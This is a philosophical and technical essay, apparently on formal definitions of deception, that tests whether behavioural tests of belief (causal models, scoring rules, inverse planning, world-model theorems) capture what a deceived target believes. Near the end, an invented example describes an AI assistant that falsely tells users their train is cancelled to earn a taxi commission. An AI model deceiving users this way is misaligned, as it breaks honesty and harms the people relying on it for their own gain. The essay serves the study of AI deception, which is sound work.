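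The modeller can instead put B between the message and the decision, which fits the everyday story. B is 1 if S defends and 0 if S retreats, and T attacks only if B is 0. These equations correctly predict what T does in response to each signal. If the modeller sets B to 0, T attacks, as the definition again requires.

Suppose that S defends and a superior officer orders T to attack. In the model, this intervention cuts the arrow from B to the decision and leaves B at 1. But under the definition, an attacking T does not act as though it knew that S was strong, so B must be 0. The modeller can't fix this by holding B at 1, because the definition rules out B being 1 when T attacks. An ordinary belief would not cause this problem, since a commander can attack under orders while still believing that the enemy is strong.

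So a graph with an arrow from the decision to B correctly represents interventions on the decision, and one with the opposite arrow correctly represents interventions on B. Drawing both arrows would create a cycle. If B and the decision depended only on each other, the equations would have two solutions, one in which T believes and holds back and one in which it does neither, and S's signal would not determine which occurred.

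A more promising idea is to make B a feature of T's policy, which at the equilibrium is to attack only if S retreats. B is 1 if, given what T has observed, this policy prescribes the decision T would make if it knew φ to be true, and T would decide differently if it knew φ to be false. When S defends, the policy prescribes holding back, so B is 1. If a superior officer then orders an attack, B stays at 1 because the policy hasn't changed. As long as nothing overrides T's policy, this version of B agrees with the original definition in every setting.

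All four combinations of B and the decision are now possible, and S's signal can cause the belief. If a weak S had retreated instead of defending, T's policy would have prescribed an attack, and B would have been 0. This is an acceptable causal chain from the signal through B to the act.

It has two limitations. First, the modeller can't also include a variable for T's policy, because that policy and S's signal together determine B by definition. Second, setting B to 0 while S defends means changing T's policy, so the modeller must specify whether S knows about the change. If S doesn't know, it still defends, and T attacks. If S knows in advance that T will attack whatever S does, S does better to defend when strong and retreat when weak. To keep B from affecting S's decision, the modeller must treat the change as a post-policy intervention.

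More importantly, B now describes what T plans to do, and a plan reflects both beliefs and wants. A T that holds back because it has run out of ammunition has the same plan as one that holds back because it fears S. The responsiveness condition excludes the first case if T would hold back even from an S it knew to be weak. It does not exclude cases where a want decides whether T holds back, but T would not hold back from an S it knew to be weak.

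Measured against all of the criteria, the three placements compare as follows:

| Criterion | B as an effect of the decision | B as a cause of the decision | B as a feature of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True counterfactuals | Fails for interventions on B | Fails for interventions on the decision | Meets it |
| Serious possibilities | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it |
| Distinct variables | Fails | Fails | Meets it if the model has no variable for the policy |
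| Independent fixability | Fails | Fails | Meets it on the same condition |
| Stable verdicts | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it |
| Intrinsic features | Meets the weaker version | Meets the weaker version | Meets the weaker version |
| Essential structure | Fails if the signal affects the decision in other ways | Fails in the same case | Fails in the same case |

Both values of B are serious possibilities. T never attacks at the equilibrium where S always defends, but in the game's other equilibrium T attacks an S that defends. Adding B also does not change the existing verdicts in the war game. If B is modelled as an effect of T's decision, it has no effects of its own. In the other two positions, it fully mediates between S's signal and T's decision. In McDonald's view, the modeller can therefore include B or leave it out.

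B is not a wholly intrinsic feature of T in any position, because it depends on what T would do with more information, and in many games this depends on the other agents' policies. A change in S's policy could then change what T believes without any change in T. B resembles Xanthippe's widowhood in this respect, and a ban on purely extrinsic features would allow widowhood.

### Doing without the variable

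Ward and colleagues can reply that none of this applies to them. Their games have no variable for belief, so belief can't be set independently of T's decision. Sahbane and colleagues likewise say that these definitions "only refer to agent behaviour".

This reply is correct about the formal definition, but it leaves a gap between that definition and the usual account of deception, in which S causes the false belief. Halpern and Hitchcock's definition of actual causation allows an effect to be any combination of statements about the values of variables, such as "T does not attack". In general, "T believes φ" is not a statement of this kind, because it is also about what T would have done in a modified game. In the war game it reduces to "T does not attack", because what T would do with the extra information is the same in every setting. We can say that S's signal caused T's belief there, but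 only in the sense that it caused T not to attack.

Another reply is to keep B and drop the decision. If B and "T holds back" always go together, a modeller can use one variable for both and avoid the logical tie. The resulting model of the war game is the original with one variable relabelled, so it meets the criteria of distinctness and independent fixability but contains no more information about T's mind than before.

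Replacing the bet with B also loses information in games with more options. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a homeowner whose front door is stuck. A variable with two values, for whether he gives the door a solid push, is enough to predict whether it opens. But if any push sets off the burglar alarm, the model needs a third value for an ordinary push. Likewise, in the guessing game, B records only whether T bets on 1. When X is 0, T wins by betting on 0 and loses by betting on 2, but B has the same value in both cases, so a model with B in place of the bet could not predict T's payoff.

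### Models with logical constraints

Standard causal models require independent fixability, but one can relax this requirement by changing the models. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) extends them to allow logical or mathematical ties between variables. For example, a doctor may want a model that includes a patient's LDL cholesterol, HDL cholesterol and the total of the two. In a standard model, someone could set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180, although 120 and 70 make 190. The extended model lists the permitted combinations of values and ignores any solution that is not on the list.

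A constraint alone is not enough, as another of their examples shows. Two researchers study heatstroke, one using Celsius and the other Fahrenheit. The combined model has a variable for each temperature and a constraint that converts between them. The weather determines the Celsius temperature, which is 35 degrees, and the patient gets heatstroke at 40 degrees or above. If someone sets the Fahrenheit temperature to 104, the equation for Celsius still gives 35, but the constraint requires 40, so the model has no solution. Beckers and colleagues therefore add an operation that disconnects a variable from its causal equation. With Celsius disconnected, setting Fahrenheit to 104 makes Celsius 40, and the patient gets heatstroke.

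The same method works for the war game. T's decision keeps its equation, B has none, and a constraint states that B is 1 exactly when T holds back, so B and the decision are two scales for one quantity, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. Suppose S defends and we ask what T would do without the belief. If we set B to 0, the model has no solution, because T's equation still makes T hold back. If we also disconnect the decision from its equation, T attacks. This answer is correct, but we got it by removing the influence of S's signal on T's decision and then inferring the decision from the definition of B.

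The constraint also excludes the case where the officer orders T to attack while T still believes that S is strong. A standard model with B before the decision gives an answer that conflicts with the definition, whereas the model with constraints gives no answer. This may be acceptable to someone who wants to combine records of decisions with records of behavioural beliefs, but it will not satisfy someone who wants to know how much of T's behaviour the belief explains.

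When T has more than two options, B is more like total cholesterol. Raising a patient's total cholesterol can mean raising LDL, which is harmful, or HDL, which is beneficial, so the effect on the arteries is ambiguous. Suppose that in the guessing game X is 0, a deceptive S reports 1, and T bets on 1 and loses. It is similarly ambiguous whether T would have won if it had not believed that X was 1, because setting B to 0 and disconnecting the bet allows either a bet on 0, which wins, or a bet on 2, which loses.

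The original definition is more informative here because it depends on what T would do if it knew that X was not 1, given S's policy. This S reports 1 only when X is 1 or 0, so T would bet on 0 and win. B records only that T's bet would have been different, not which bet it would have been.

### A separate variable for the mental state

A modeller could instead add a variable, M, for T's state of mind, such as T's credence that S is strong, as some definitions of deception do. S's signal affects M, and M affects T's decision, but M is not defined in terms of that decision. T can attack even with a high credence that S is strong, because of orders, anger or an accident. The belief and the act therefore meet the requirements of distinctness and independent fixability.

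M can also represent S deterring T without changing T's credence, which no version of B can. Suppose that defending a position reduces T's payoff from attacking it by 0.5, and that T's credence that S is strong is 0.4 whatever S does. If S retreats, T expects 0.6 from attacking and 0.4 from holding back, so it attacks. If S defends, the expected value of attacking falls to 0.1, so T holds back. T would still attack a defended S that it knew to be weak, expecting 0.5 rather than 0, so the responsiveness condition holds. B therefore changes from 0 to 1 when S defends, and T counts as believing that S is strong, although its credence is still 0.4.

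In more realistic cases, defending would both raise T's credence that S is strong and make attacking worse for T. T's credence would then partially mediate between S's signal and T's decision, so by McDonald's criterion an apt model would have to include it. The behavioural belief B can't replace T's credence in these cases, where an apt model most needs a belief variable, because in the war game B always has the value that goes with T's decision, however the signal produced that decision.

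In the interventionist approach to causation, which Woodward developed, M is a cause of T's decision if an ideal intervention on M would change the decision. An ideal intervention must not affect the decision except through M. The philosopher Markus Eronen has argued that interventions on psychological states tend to change other states as well. If so, it is hard to tell which of the changed states caused what the person did next.

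An experimenter who wants to lower T's credence that S is strong might have a spy report that S is weak. The report could also make T trust the spy more, worry about a trap, or suspect that S's allies are weak too. If T then attacks, the reason may be the lower credence or any of these other changes. McDonald describes a similar problem with a barometer. Changing the air pressure changes both the barometer's reading and the chance of a storm, but this does not show that the reading causes storms. Testing whether it does would require interfering with the barometer's mechanism, and nobody has comparable access to T's credence.

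An interventionist can answer that the problem is with testing the causal claim, not with its meaning. It may be true that T would have attacked if its credence had been lower and everything else had stayed the same, even if no experimenter can bring this about. The problem with B is more serious, because B's definition makes it impossible to force T to attack while keeping B at 1, so better experiments would not help.

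A side effect is harmful only if it influences the decision by a route other than the belief, such as fear of a trap. If T infers from S's weakness that an attack would succeed, that inference is part of how the belief leads to the decision, so it does not compete with the belief as an explanation. An experimenter can vary how the belief is produced, using a spy in one trial, an aerial photograph in another and a captured letter in a third. These methods would have different side effects, so if T attacked each time, the shared belief would be the most likely cause. This inference still depends on having identified the other routes, and the experimenter would miss a side effect that all three methods shared.

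Beliefs can also be logically tied to one another. If T's credence that S is strong is 0.9, a coherent T has a credence of 0.1 that S is not, so a model should not have a separate variable for each. Similarly, a coherent T's credence that S is strong and well supplied can't exceed its credence that S is strong. Whether such variables violate independent fixability again depends on what we hold fixed, because real people can have incoherent credences but the perfectly rational agents that game theorists usually assume cannot. A modeller who includes several beliefs of a rational agent may therefore need constraints between those beliefs, even if none are needed between a belief and an act.

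Finally, M needs an equation, and Ward and colleagues left belief out of the graph partly to avoid guessing one. If a modeller estimates M from the decision under study, they have no independent information about it, and M differs from B only in name. The modeller needs other evidence of what T believes, such as what T says when asked or how it chooses in other situations.

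## What decisions can and cannot reveal about beliefs

T's other decisions are one source of evidence about its state of mind. Philosophers and economists have known since the 1920s how to derive a person's credences from choices among bets if they know how much the person values each outcome, but without that knowledge a choice reveals little about the person's credences.

### Credences from choices among bets

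Frank Ramsey's method begins with an "ethically neutral" event, one that the person does not care about for its own sake. Suppose a coin toss is such an event for Ann. An observer offers her a car on heads and a bicycle on tails, or the other way round, and she has no preference between the offers. If she thought either side more likely, she would want the car on that side, so her credence in heads must be one half.

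The observer can now use the coin to measure how much Ann values things. If she is indifferent between a motorcycle for certain and a toss for the car or the bicycle, the motorcycle's value lies halfway between the other two. More comparisons of this kind give a full scale of values, or utilities. With that scale, the observer can find Ann's credence in anything else. If she is indifferent between a sure prize m and a bet that pays x if it rains and y if it does not, her credence in rain is

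c = (u(m) − u(y)) / (u(x) − u(y)),

where u is utility. With the car at 1 and the bicycle at 0, an Ann who would swap the bet for a sure prize worth 0.7 has a credence of 0.7.

Leonard Savage worked with acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. He proved that if a person's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, the person chooses as though maximising

v(f) = p(s₁)u(f(s₁)) + … + p(sₙ)u(f(sₙ)),

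where f is an act, s₁ to sₙ are the states, and p gives the person's credence in each state. Some of the axioms require consistency, such as never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Others require that Ann's preference between two prizes be the same in every state, and that the event she would rather bet on not depend on the size of the prize. Savage also proved that only one p fits the person's preferences, as long as u is the same in every state.

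Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Savage had promised that an observer could identify beliefs from choices alone. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, argues that this theorem only seems to make that possible, because it depends on an assumption about utility that the choices can't confirm. The theorem also requires a complete ranking of all acts, including ones that nobody will ever offer.

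### What one decision reveals

In the war game, T makes a single choice. Suppose that attacking a weak S is worth a to T, sparing a strong S is worth b, and either mistake is worth nothing. If T's credence that S is weak is w, attacking has an expected value of wa and holding back has an expected value of (1 − w)b. T therefore attacks when

w > b / (a + b).

In the original game, a and b are both 1, so the threshold is 1/2. T's credence that S is weak is 0.1, which is below the threshold, so T holds back. If a is 19 and everything else stays the same, including S's policy of always defending, the threshold falls to 1/20. T then attacks, because it expects 1.9 from attacking and 0.9 from holding back. These policies no longer form an equilibrium, because a weak S that expects an attack does better to retreat.

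T's credence that S is weak is still 0.1, but the behavioural test now gives the opposite result. T attacks, as it would if it knew that S was weak, and it would hold back if it knew that S was strong, so by the test T believes that S is weak. S is strong in 90% of games, so T counts as having a false belief in those games, even though its credence matches the proportion of weak opponents.

Similarly, a homeowner who buys fire insurance acts as she would if she knew her house was going to burn down, and she wouldn't buy it if she knew the house was safe from fire. The test therefore implies that she believes her house will burn down, even if she thinks a fire is unlikely.

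If T attacks, an observer who knows the stakes can infer that T's credence in "S is weak" is above the threshold. An observer who doesn't know the stakes can infer only that T isn't certain that S is strong, because attacking is worthwhile at any credence above zero if a is large enough.

Several decisions at different stakes reveal more. Suppose the observer keeps b at 1 and raises a:

| Value of attacking a weak S (a) | Threshold | T's decision at a credence of 0.1 |
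|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Hold back |
| 3 | 0.25 | Hold back |
| 7 | 0.125 | Hold back |
| 15 | 0.0625 | Attack |

These four decisions place T's credence between 0.0625 and 0.125, and further decisions could narrow the range as much as the observer likes. This is another form of Ramsey's method. It works only if T's credence stays the same across decisions and the observer is right about a and b.

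### The same choices from different beliefs

Two versions of T can have different beliefs and still make the same decision. A confident T has a credence of 0.1 that S is weak, and a and b are both 1. An undecided T has a credence of 0.5, with a equal to 1 and b equal to 9. The confident T expects 0.1 from attacking and 0.9 from holding back, while the undecided T expects 0.5 and 4.5. Both expect nine times as much from holding back as from attacking, so both hold back.

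Varying the stakes does not distinguish the confident T from the undecided T. Suppose the observer multiplies the reward for attacking a weak S by A and the reward for sparing a strong S by B. The confident T attacks when 0.1A is greater than 0.9B, and the undecided T attacks when 0.5A is greater than 4.5B. Both conditions reduce to A > 9B, so an observer who offered the undecided T the four stakes in the table would also conclude that its credence was between 0.0625 and 0.125.

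The undecided T may still be rational. If the rewards are supplies, T may need them nine times as badly when it has a strong neighbour. Economists call this state-dependent utility, because an outcome's value depends on the state in which the person receives it.

The trick works for any number of states. We can replace a person's credences p with any other credences q, provided both are above zero in every state, if we also multiply the person's utility in each state s by p(s)/q(s). The product of credence and utility then stays the same in every state, so every act keeps its expected utility and the person makes the same choices. As Baccelli points out, the new credences and utilities satisfy Savage's axioms whenever the old ones did. Savage's uniqueness result holds only because he considered utilities that are the same in every state, a restriction the economist Edi Karni has called a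 convention with no consequences for choice.

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane explained the problem in 1990 with an example about currencies. In a version of it, a dollar buys one pound if an event E occurs and half a pound if it does not. Ann is indifferent between winning a dollar if E occurs and winning a dollar if it does not. An economist who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases infers that her credence in E is one half. But a pound is worth one dollar if E occurs and two if it does not, so Ann is also indifferent between winning two pounds if E occurs and winning one pound if it does not. From the same preferences, a second economist who assumes that a pound is worth the same to her in both cases infers a credence of one third.

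Ramsey's coin does not solve the problem. Ann's indifference between the two offers shows a credence of one half in heads only if she values a car equally after heads and after tails. Ramsey assumed this equality by requiring the event to be ethically neutral, and Ann's choices among bets can't confirm it.

Most of the several remedies need more than a record of ordinary bets. One is to observe people who can influence which state occurs. Suppose T will receive a fixed prize whatever S's type, and someone offers to make S stronger for a small fee. If T has no other reason to care about S's strength, the confident T will refuse, because it values the prize equally either way. The undecided T may well pay, because it values the prize nine times as much when S is strong. Jacques Drèze and Aldo Rustichini hold that observers can separate credences from state-dependent utilities only in cases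 like this. The remedy is unavailable in the war game, where chance determines S's type and T cannot change it.

Baccelli disagrees that influence is necessary. He argues that the problem is less severe in some rivals to expected utility theory, such as models in which people have a set of probabilities and judge each act by its worst expected value. He thinks this makes the problem more complicated than economists who want to infer beliefs from choices alone had thought, and he doesn't regard it as good news for them. Others would ask people what they believe. Robert Nau treats a person's true probabilities as something only verbal reports can reveal, and Karni and David Schmeidler have considered such reports as additional data.

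The behavioural test attributes the belief that S is strong to both versions of T, but in the ordinary sense only the confident T believes it. The undecided T holds back because mistaking a strong S for a weak one would have serious consequences. This mismatch causes trouble when someone applies a causal game to a real target, but not inside the game, where the modeller stipulates T's payoffs.

### What the belief is about

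Even an observer who knew T's payoffs could not tell from T's decision which proposition it believes. In the war game, an attack fails exactly when S is strong. T would hold back if it knew either that S was strong or that an attack would fail, and it would attack if it knew that either proposition was false. Under the test, T therefore counts as having both beliefs or neither.

This matters when one proposition can be true while the other is false. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a storm that T can't foresee and that would make any attack fail. If S is weak and a storm is coming, "S is strong" is false and "an attack would fail" is true. T holds back, so by the test it believes both. Whether S has deceived T then depends on which proposition the modeller wrote down.

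The test can also attribute beliefs about matters that T has never considered. Let φ be "S is strong and it is not raining in Lima", and suppose T would give "it is not raining in Lima" a credence of 0.95, independently of S's strength. If T learned that φ was true, it would hold back. If it learned only that φ was false, the explanation might be a weak S or rain in Lima. The probability that S is strong would then be

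(0.9 × 0.05) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.145 ≈ 0.31,

and at equal stakes T would attack. Both halves of the test hold, so T believes φ. If S is strong but it is raining in Lima, T has a false belief by this definition, although its decision was right and had nothing to do with the weather. The responsiveness condition excludes an irrelevant claim on its own, but not one that a modeller has joined to a relevant claim.

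A modeller can avoid such cases by choosing sensible propositions, but that choice relies on a prior view of what T is thinking about, which the decision does not reveal.

### Scoring rules

An observer can learn much more about a belief by designing the decision. A proper scoring rule sets payments so that people expect to earn the most by reporting their true credence. The best known is the quadratic rule, or Brier score. Under this rule, T reports a credence r between 0 and 1 that S is strong, then receives 1 − (1 − r)² if S is strong and 1 − r² if S is weak.

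If T's credence is c, its expected payment is

c[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − c)(1 − r²) = 1 − c + 2cr − r².

The slope of this expression with respect to r is 2(c − r), so the expected payment is highest when r = c. Any other report lowers it by (r − c)². If T's credence is 0.9, its expected payment is 0.91 for reporting 0.9, 0.90 for reporting 1, and 0.75 for reporting 0.5.

The scheme would not work without the squares. Suppose it paid r if S was strong and 1 − r if S was weak. The expected payment would be cr + (1 − c)(1 − r), so anyone with a credence above one half would do best to report 1. The observer would learn only whether T's credence was above or below one half, as with the decision whether to attack.

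A quadratic rule still assumes that T wants the largest expected payment and values a payment equally whether S is strong or weak. The undecided T violates the second assumption. It weights a payment nine times as heavily when S is strong, so its best report is

r = (0.5 × 9) / (0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.9.

It reports 0.9 although its credence is 0.5, just as it chose the same bets as the confident T. Scoring rules remove the dependence on a single threshold but not on utilities. Their practical advantage is that the experimenter can choose small rewards, which are unlikely to matter more in one state than in another.

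### Inferring beliefs from a sequence of actions

People routinely attribute beliefs to one another without offering bets. Cognitive scientists model this as inverse planning, in which an observer works out which combination of goals and beliefs would make a person's actions sensible. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) tested such a model with a puzzle in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*. A player in a maze tries to reach one of four gems, some behind coloured doors. Each door needs a key of its own colour, and some keys are hidden in boxes. The player knows what is in the boxes, but the observer does not.

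If the player picks up a red key that only the circular gem requires, that gem is probably the goal. If reaching it also requires a blue key, and the player walks past box 1, the player probably does not believe that box 1 contains a blue key. The model makes these inferences by applying Bayes' rule to every combination of a goal and an arrangement of keys, giving more weight to those under which the observed steps are efficient. It allows for mistakes by making less efficient actions less likely, but not impossible.

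The researchers showed 18 of these puzzles to 100 people, each of whom rated nine. The model's ratings of statements such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1" correlated at 0.92 with the participants' ratings. Ratings from a simpler model, which assumed the player always moves physically closer to the gem, correlated at 0.19 at most.

These figures measure agreement with human observers, who could be wrong about what a player believes. The model also assumes that the player has complete and correct knowledge, so it can't represent a deceived player. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this as a key limitation.

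In a follow-up study, *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025) allowed false beliefs and told observers the player's goal. They asked 41 people to rank three plausible statements about the player's beliefs by how likely they would be to use each as a description. For instance, when a player who needs a blue key walks to box 1, one could say that the player thinks the key is there or that the player believes box 2 is empty. A statement's causal relevance to the player's actions predicted the rankings well (a correlation of 0.81), while its probability alone predicted them poorly (0.36).

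Ying and colleagues' measure of causal relevance resembles the behavioural test. It combines the probability that the player would act as observed with the belief and the probability that the player would act differently without it. But they intervene on a belief that their model represents separately from the action, and they use the result to predict which of several plausible beliefs an observer will mention. The player may have other beliefs besides the one that is natural to mention.

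Inverse planning gets more from behaviour than the behavioural test does because each step of a route is a further decision, and because the model contains a short list of possible goals. No gem is worth more when the keys are in one place than in another, so state-dependent utility can't arise. The allowance for mistakes adds another unknown. Apply the same rule to the war game with equal stakes, so that T holds back with probability

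1 / (1 + e^(−β(2c − 1))),

where c is T's credence that S is strong and β measures how reliably T picks the better option. A T with c = 0.9 and β = 1 holds back 69% of the time. So does a T with c = 0.6 and β = 4. An observer could watch either of them play this game a thousand times without finding out which it was.

### Extracting a world model from a policy

Some recent theorems suggest that an agent's behaviour can reveal much more. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) considered an agent that makes good decisions both in its usual environment and after a wide range of known changes to it. They proved that an observer with access to the agent's policies under all these changes can almost always reconstruct a causal model of the environment, including variables that the agent can't see. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction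 has small errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's best decision switches. In the war game, for example, suppose a saboteur makes S weak with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone, and T knows this. S still always defends. If T's credence that S is weak was w without the saboteur, it is now q + (1 − q)w. At equal stakes, T starts to attack when this exceeds one half. An observer who finds that T switches at q = 4/9 can solve for w and get 0.1.

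Richens and Everitt give the example of a robust agent who is a doctor moving to a ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To assess their risks without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases, how the diseases cause symptoms, and so on. The theorem also requires the observer to know the agent's utility function. Richens and Everitt proved it only for cases where the agent's decision does not affect the environment on which its payoff depends, but they expected it to extend to cases where the decision does.

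*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the agent's goals instead of its environment. In a simple example, a light comes on with some fixed probability whenever the agent pulls a lever. The observer asks the agent to press a green or red button before pulling the lever n times. The agent succeeds if it pressed green and the light comes on at most k times, or if it pressed red and the light comes on more than k times. A competent agent presses the button that gives it the better chance of success. By varying k and finding where the agent switches buttons, the observer can estimate how often the light comes on.

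In general, the error in the estimated probability P of any transition in the environment is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Here n is the largest number of successive subgoals that the agent can handle, and the failure rate δ is the largest proportion by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. For an event with a probability of one half and an agent with δ = 0, the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.1 when n is 51, but n must be 5,001 to guarantee an error of at most 0.01.

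These guarantees do not hold for an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from such an agent's policy, even if the policy is optimal. This doesn't contradict the threshold formula, which uses bets with known stakes rather than goals that the agent either achieves or does not. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of their procedure on simulated agents in an environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which made the guarantee uninformative, but the procedure still recovered a fairly accurate model on average.

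The original proof applies to agents that see the whole state of the environment and never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions but requires δ to be below one half. An agent that chooses between the two buttons by tossing a coin achieves at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choice reveals nothing about the light.

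In the extension to partly hidden environments, the policy of an agent that can't distinguish any states from one another may still encode the true transition probabilities. This is because the goals refer to the real states, and the agent can achieve such a goal without finding out that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

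Richens and colleagues advise against treating the recovered model as a record of what the agent believes. Their theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information in the model, but not how the agent uses that information or what it knows in any deeper sense. They contrast their aim with Savage's. His method fits a set of beliefs to the agent's behaviour, whether or not those beliefs have any relation to the world. Their theorems can recover facts about the world because they assume that the agent is good at acting in it.

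That assumption is awkward for the study of deception. T can be wrong about a particular S while having accurate probabilities overall, as in the original war game. But a target whose probabilities are themselves wrong will do badly in some environments or at some goals, and the worse it does, the weaker the guarantee. Richens and colleagues offer a variant that replaces the real environment with the agent's own model of it. If the agent acts nearly as well as possible, judged by that model, the same procedure recovers the model, however inaccurate it is. This variant comes closest to what a theory of deception needs, but it assumes from the start that the agent has a model and follows it closely. It also assumes that success at a goal is worth the same however the agent achieves it. If an agent cared twice as much about succeeding with the red button as with the green one, it would switch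 at a different k, and the observer would infer the wrong probability.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can still infer with data from only one environment. They imagine a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments and has learned the exact effects of each on its patients, including on their blood pressure. Doctors then consider using it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The researchers construct two models of the disease that both fit everything the system has seen and done. One implies that the first treatment is better for the new patients, and the other implies that the second is. An observer can't tell which model the system has learned, so can't predict which treatment it will choose for them.

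The observer can still set limits on the system's preference for one treatment over the other. The preference could lie anywhere from −1 to 1, and the system's past behaviour narrows this range to between −0.4 and 0.8. The limits widen if the system pursues something merely correlated with the patients' recorded health, and they return to −1 and 1 if the observer knows nothing about what it pursues. The behavioural test also depends on decisions that nobody has observed, since T faces at most one of the situations "knows that φ" and "knows that φ is false", and usually neither. If T is a program, researchers can often observe the missing decisions by running it again.

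### A human buyer

An observer cannot rerun a person's decision under different conditions, but a single decision can still reveal something about the person's beliefs. Suppose an AI system tells Maria that a used car is sound, and she buys it for €4,000. A sound car would be worth €6,000 to her and an unsound one €1,000. If her credence that the car is sound is c, her expected gain in euros from buying is 2,000c − 3,000(1 − c), which is positive when c is above 0.6. An observer who knows what the car is worth to her can therefore infer from the purchase that her credence is above 0.6.

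The highest price she would pay in a negotiation would be more informative. It should be 1,000 + 5,000c, so a limit of €4,500 implies a credence of 0.7. But if a sound car were worth €8,000 to her, the same limit would imply a credence of 0.5. Real buyers seldom know these values exactly, and a seller or an AI company is even less likely to.

Maria's actions before the purchase can also help reveal her beliefs. Suppose she first pays a mechanic €300 for a completely reliable inspection. The inspection is worth up to €3,000(1 − c) to someone who would otherwise buy the car, so if Maria pays for it, her credence c is below 0.9. Inverse planning can use such steps, but it requires a list of her possible goals, and the goals of people who consult an AI system are rarely limited to a short, known list like the four gems.

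The conditions of the world-model theorems are much harder to meet. An observer would need Maria's choices across a large family of environments or goals, with her beliefs unchanged throughout and her performance close to the best possible. But her beliefs would change as she learned from the questions, and her performance would drop as she got tired, long before the observer had enough choices.

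A scoring rule requires only one answer from her and a later inspection to establish whether the car is sound. But an unsound car would leave her short of money, which could make the payment worth more to her. If it were worth twice as much, her best report at a credence of 0.7 that the car is sound would be 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.6), or about 0.54.

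## Users who believe without acting, and act without believing

Even an observer who knows what a person wants can infer the wrong belief from the person's decision. In an invented example, an AI assistant tells a user at 17:30 that the 18:00 train is cancelled, when it is running on time. The user can take a taxi or go to the station. The train is cheaper, so she would go to the station if she knew it was running and take a taxi if she knew it was not.

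The assistant earns a commission of 2 whenever the user takes a taxi and loses 1 for making a false statement. When the train is running, it nets 1 by lying and nothing by telling the truth. When the train is cancelled, it earns 2 by saying so, so it reports a cancellation in both cases. The user does not know about the commission and has always found the assistant reliable.

Let φ be "the 18:00 train is cancelled". A user who trusts the assistant takes a taxi. She would do the same if she knew that φ was true, but would go to the station if she knew that φ was false, so by the behavioural test she falsely believes φ. The other two conditions for deception also hold. If she had been going to take the taxi regardless, the assistant would have told the truth and earned 2 instead of 1, so it intends to bring about her decision. It sends the same message whether or not the train is cancelled,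 so by the same test it does not believe φ. This counts as deception under the definition, in agreement with ordinary judgement.

### Seven users and one false message

In the table, the message stays the same and the user changes. The ordinary verdict is based on the everyday sense of belief, which Mandelbaum and Ballarini (*Belief*, 2025) describe as the attitude we have when we regard something as true.

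| User | Decision | If she knew the train was cancelled | If she knew it was running | Two-part test | Ordinary verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the assistant | Taxi | Taxi | Station | Believes the claim | Believes the claim |
| Believes the claim, but was taking a taxi anyway | Taxi | Taxi | Taxi | No belief either way | Believes the claim |
| Is only curious | None | None | None | Does not apply | Believes the claim |
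| Disbelieves the claim | Station | Taxi | Station | Believes the train is running | Believes the train is running |
| Believes the claim, but goes to the station out of habit | Station | Taxi | Station | Believes the train is running | Believes the claim |
| Doubts the claim, but follows her employer's rule | Taxi | Taxi | Station | Believes the claim | Doubts the claim |
| Passes the claim to a colleague, who acts on it | None | None | None | Does not apply | Believes the claim |

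The user who was taking a taxi anyway has two heavy suitcases and booked the ride that morning. Nothing she could learn about the train would change her plans, so the responsiveness condition fails and, according to the test, she has no belief about it. Yet she believes the 18:00 is cancelled and would be surprised to see it leave. The assistant doesn't know about her suitcases, and it lied to her for the same reason it lies to everyone else. It deceived her in the ordinary sense, although the lie didn't change how she travelled.

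Dropping the responsiveness condition would not help, since she would then count as believing both that the train was cancelled and that it was running. The condition reflects an old behaviourist principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on behaviourism illustrates it with someone who would behave the same way whether she believed it was raining or was thinking that the sun was bright. A behaviourist sees no grounds for attributing one state to her rather than the other. This is reasonable as a rule about evidence, but under the definition a user whose belief an observer can't infer counts as having no belief.

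The model has no decision variable for the curious user. She is at home, has no travel plans and simply likes to know about trains, so she makes none of the three decisions that the test compares. A modeller could give her a token decision, such as whether to go on reading, but the responsiveness condition would then fail, because she would go on reading whatever she knew about the train. The assistant also cannot satisfy the intention condition, which requires it to intend to bring about a decision of hers.

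The user who passes the claim on is also missing a decision, but here the modeller can easily supply one. Suppose she works from home and her colleague takes the taxi. A model that contains only travel decisions has one for the colleague and none for her, so the definition can report that the assistant deceived the colleague, but not that it deceived the person it actually spoke to. But she also chose what to write. She wrote that the train was cancelled, as she would have if she had known it was, and she would have written that it was on time if she had known that. With this decision in the model, she believes the claim. (The same addition would not help with a secretary who forwards every travel alert unread or read, whatever she thinks of it.)

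The test fails for a third reason in the case of habit. This user read the message and believed it, then walked to the station as she does every evening. Her decision does not match the one she would make if she knew that the train was cancelled, so she fails the first half of the test. Under the definition, that decision is a best response to the new information, which does not allow for habit. One could object that she would have gone to the station out of habit even if she had known. In that case she would have gone under all three conditions, and the test would still not attribute to her the belief she has about the train.

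Her three decisions are also the same as those of the user who disbelieves the assistant. A more cautious user could make them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the philosopher Michael Bratman's example of someone who believes a ladder is stable but checks it before climbing because so much depends on it. This is belief without acceptance. Similarly, a user might believe the assistant but still check the departure board before spending €80 on a taxi.

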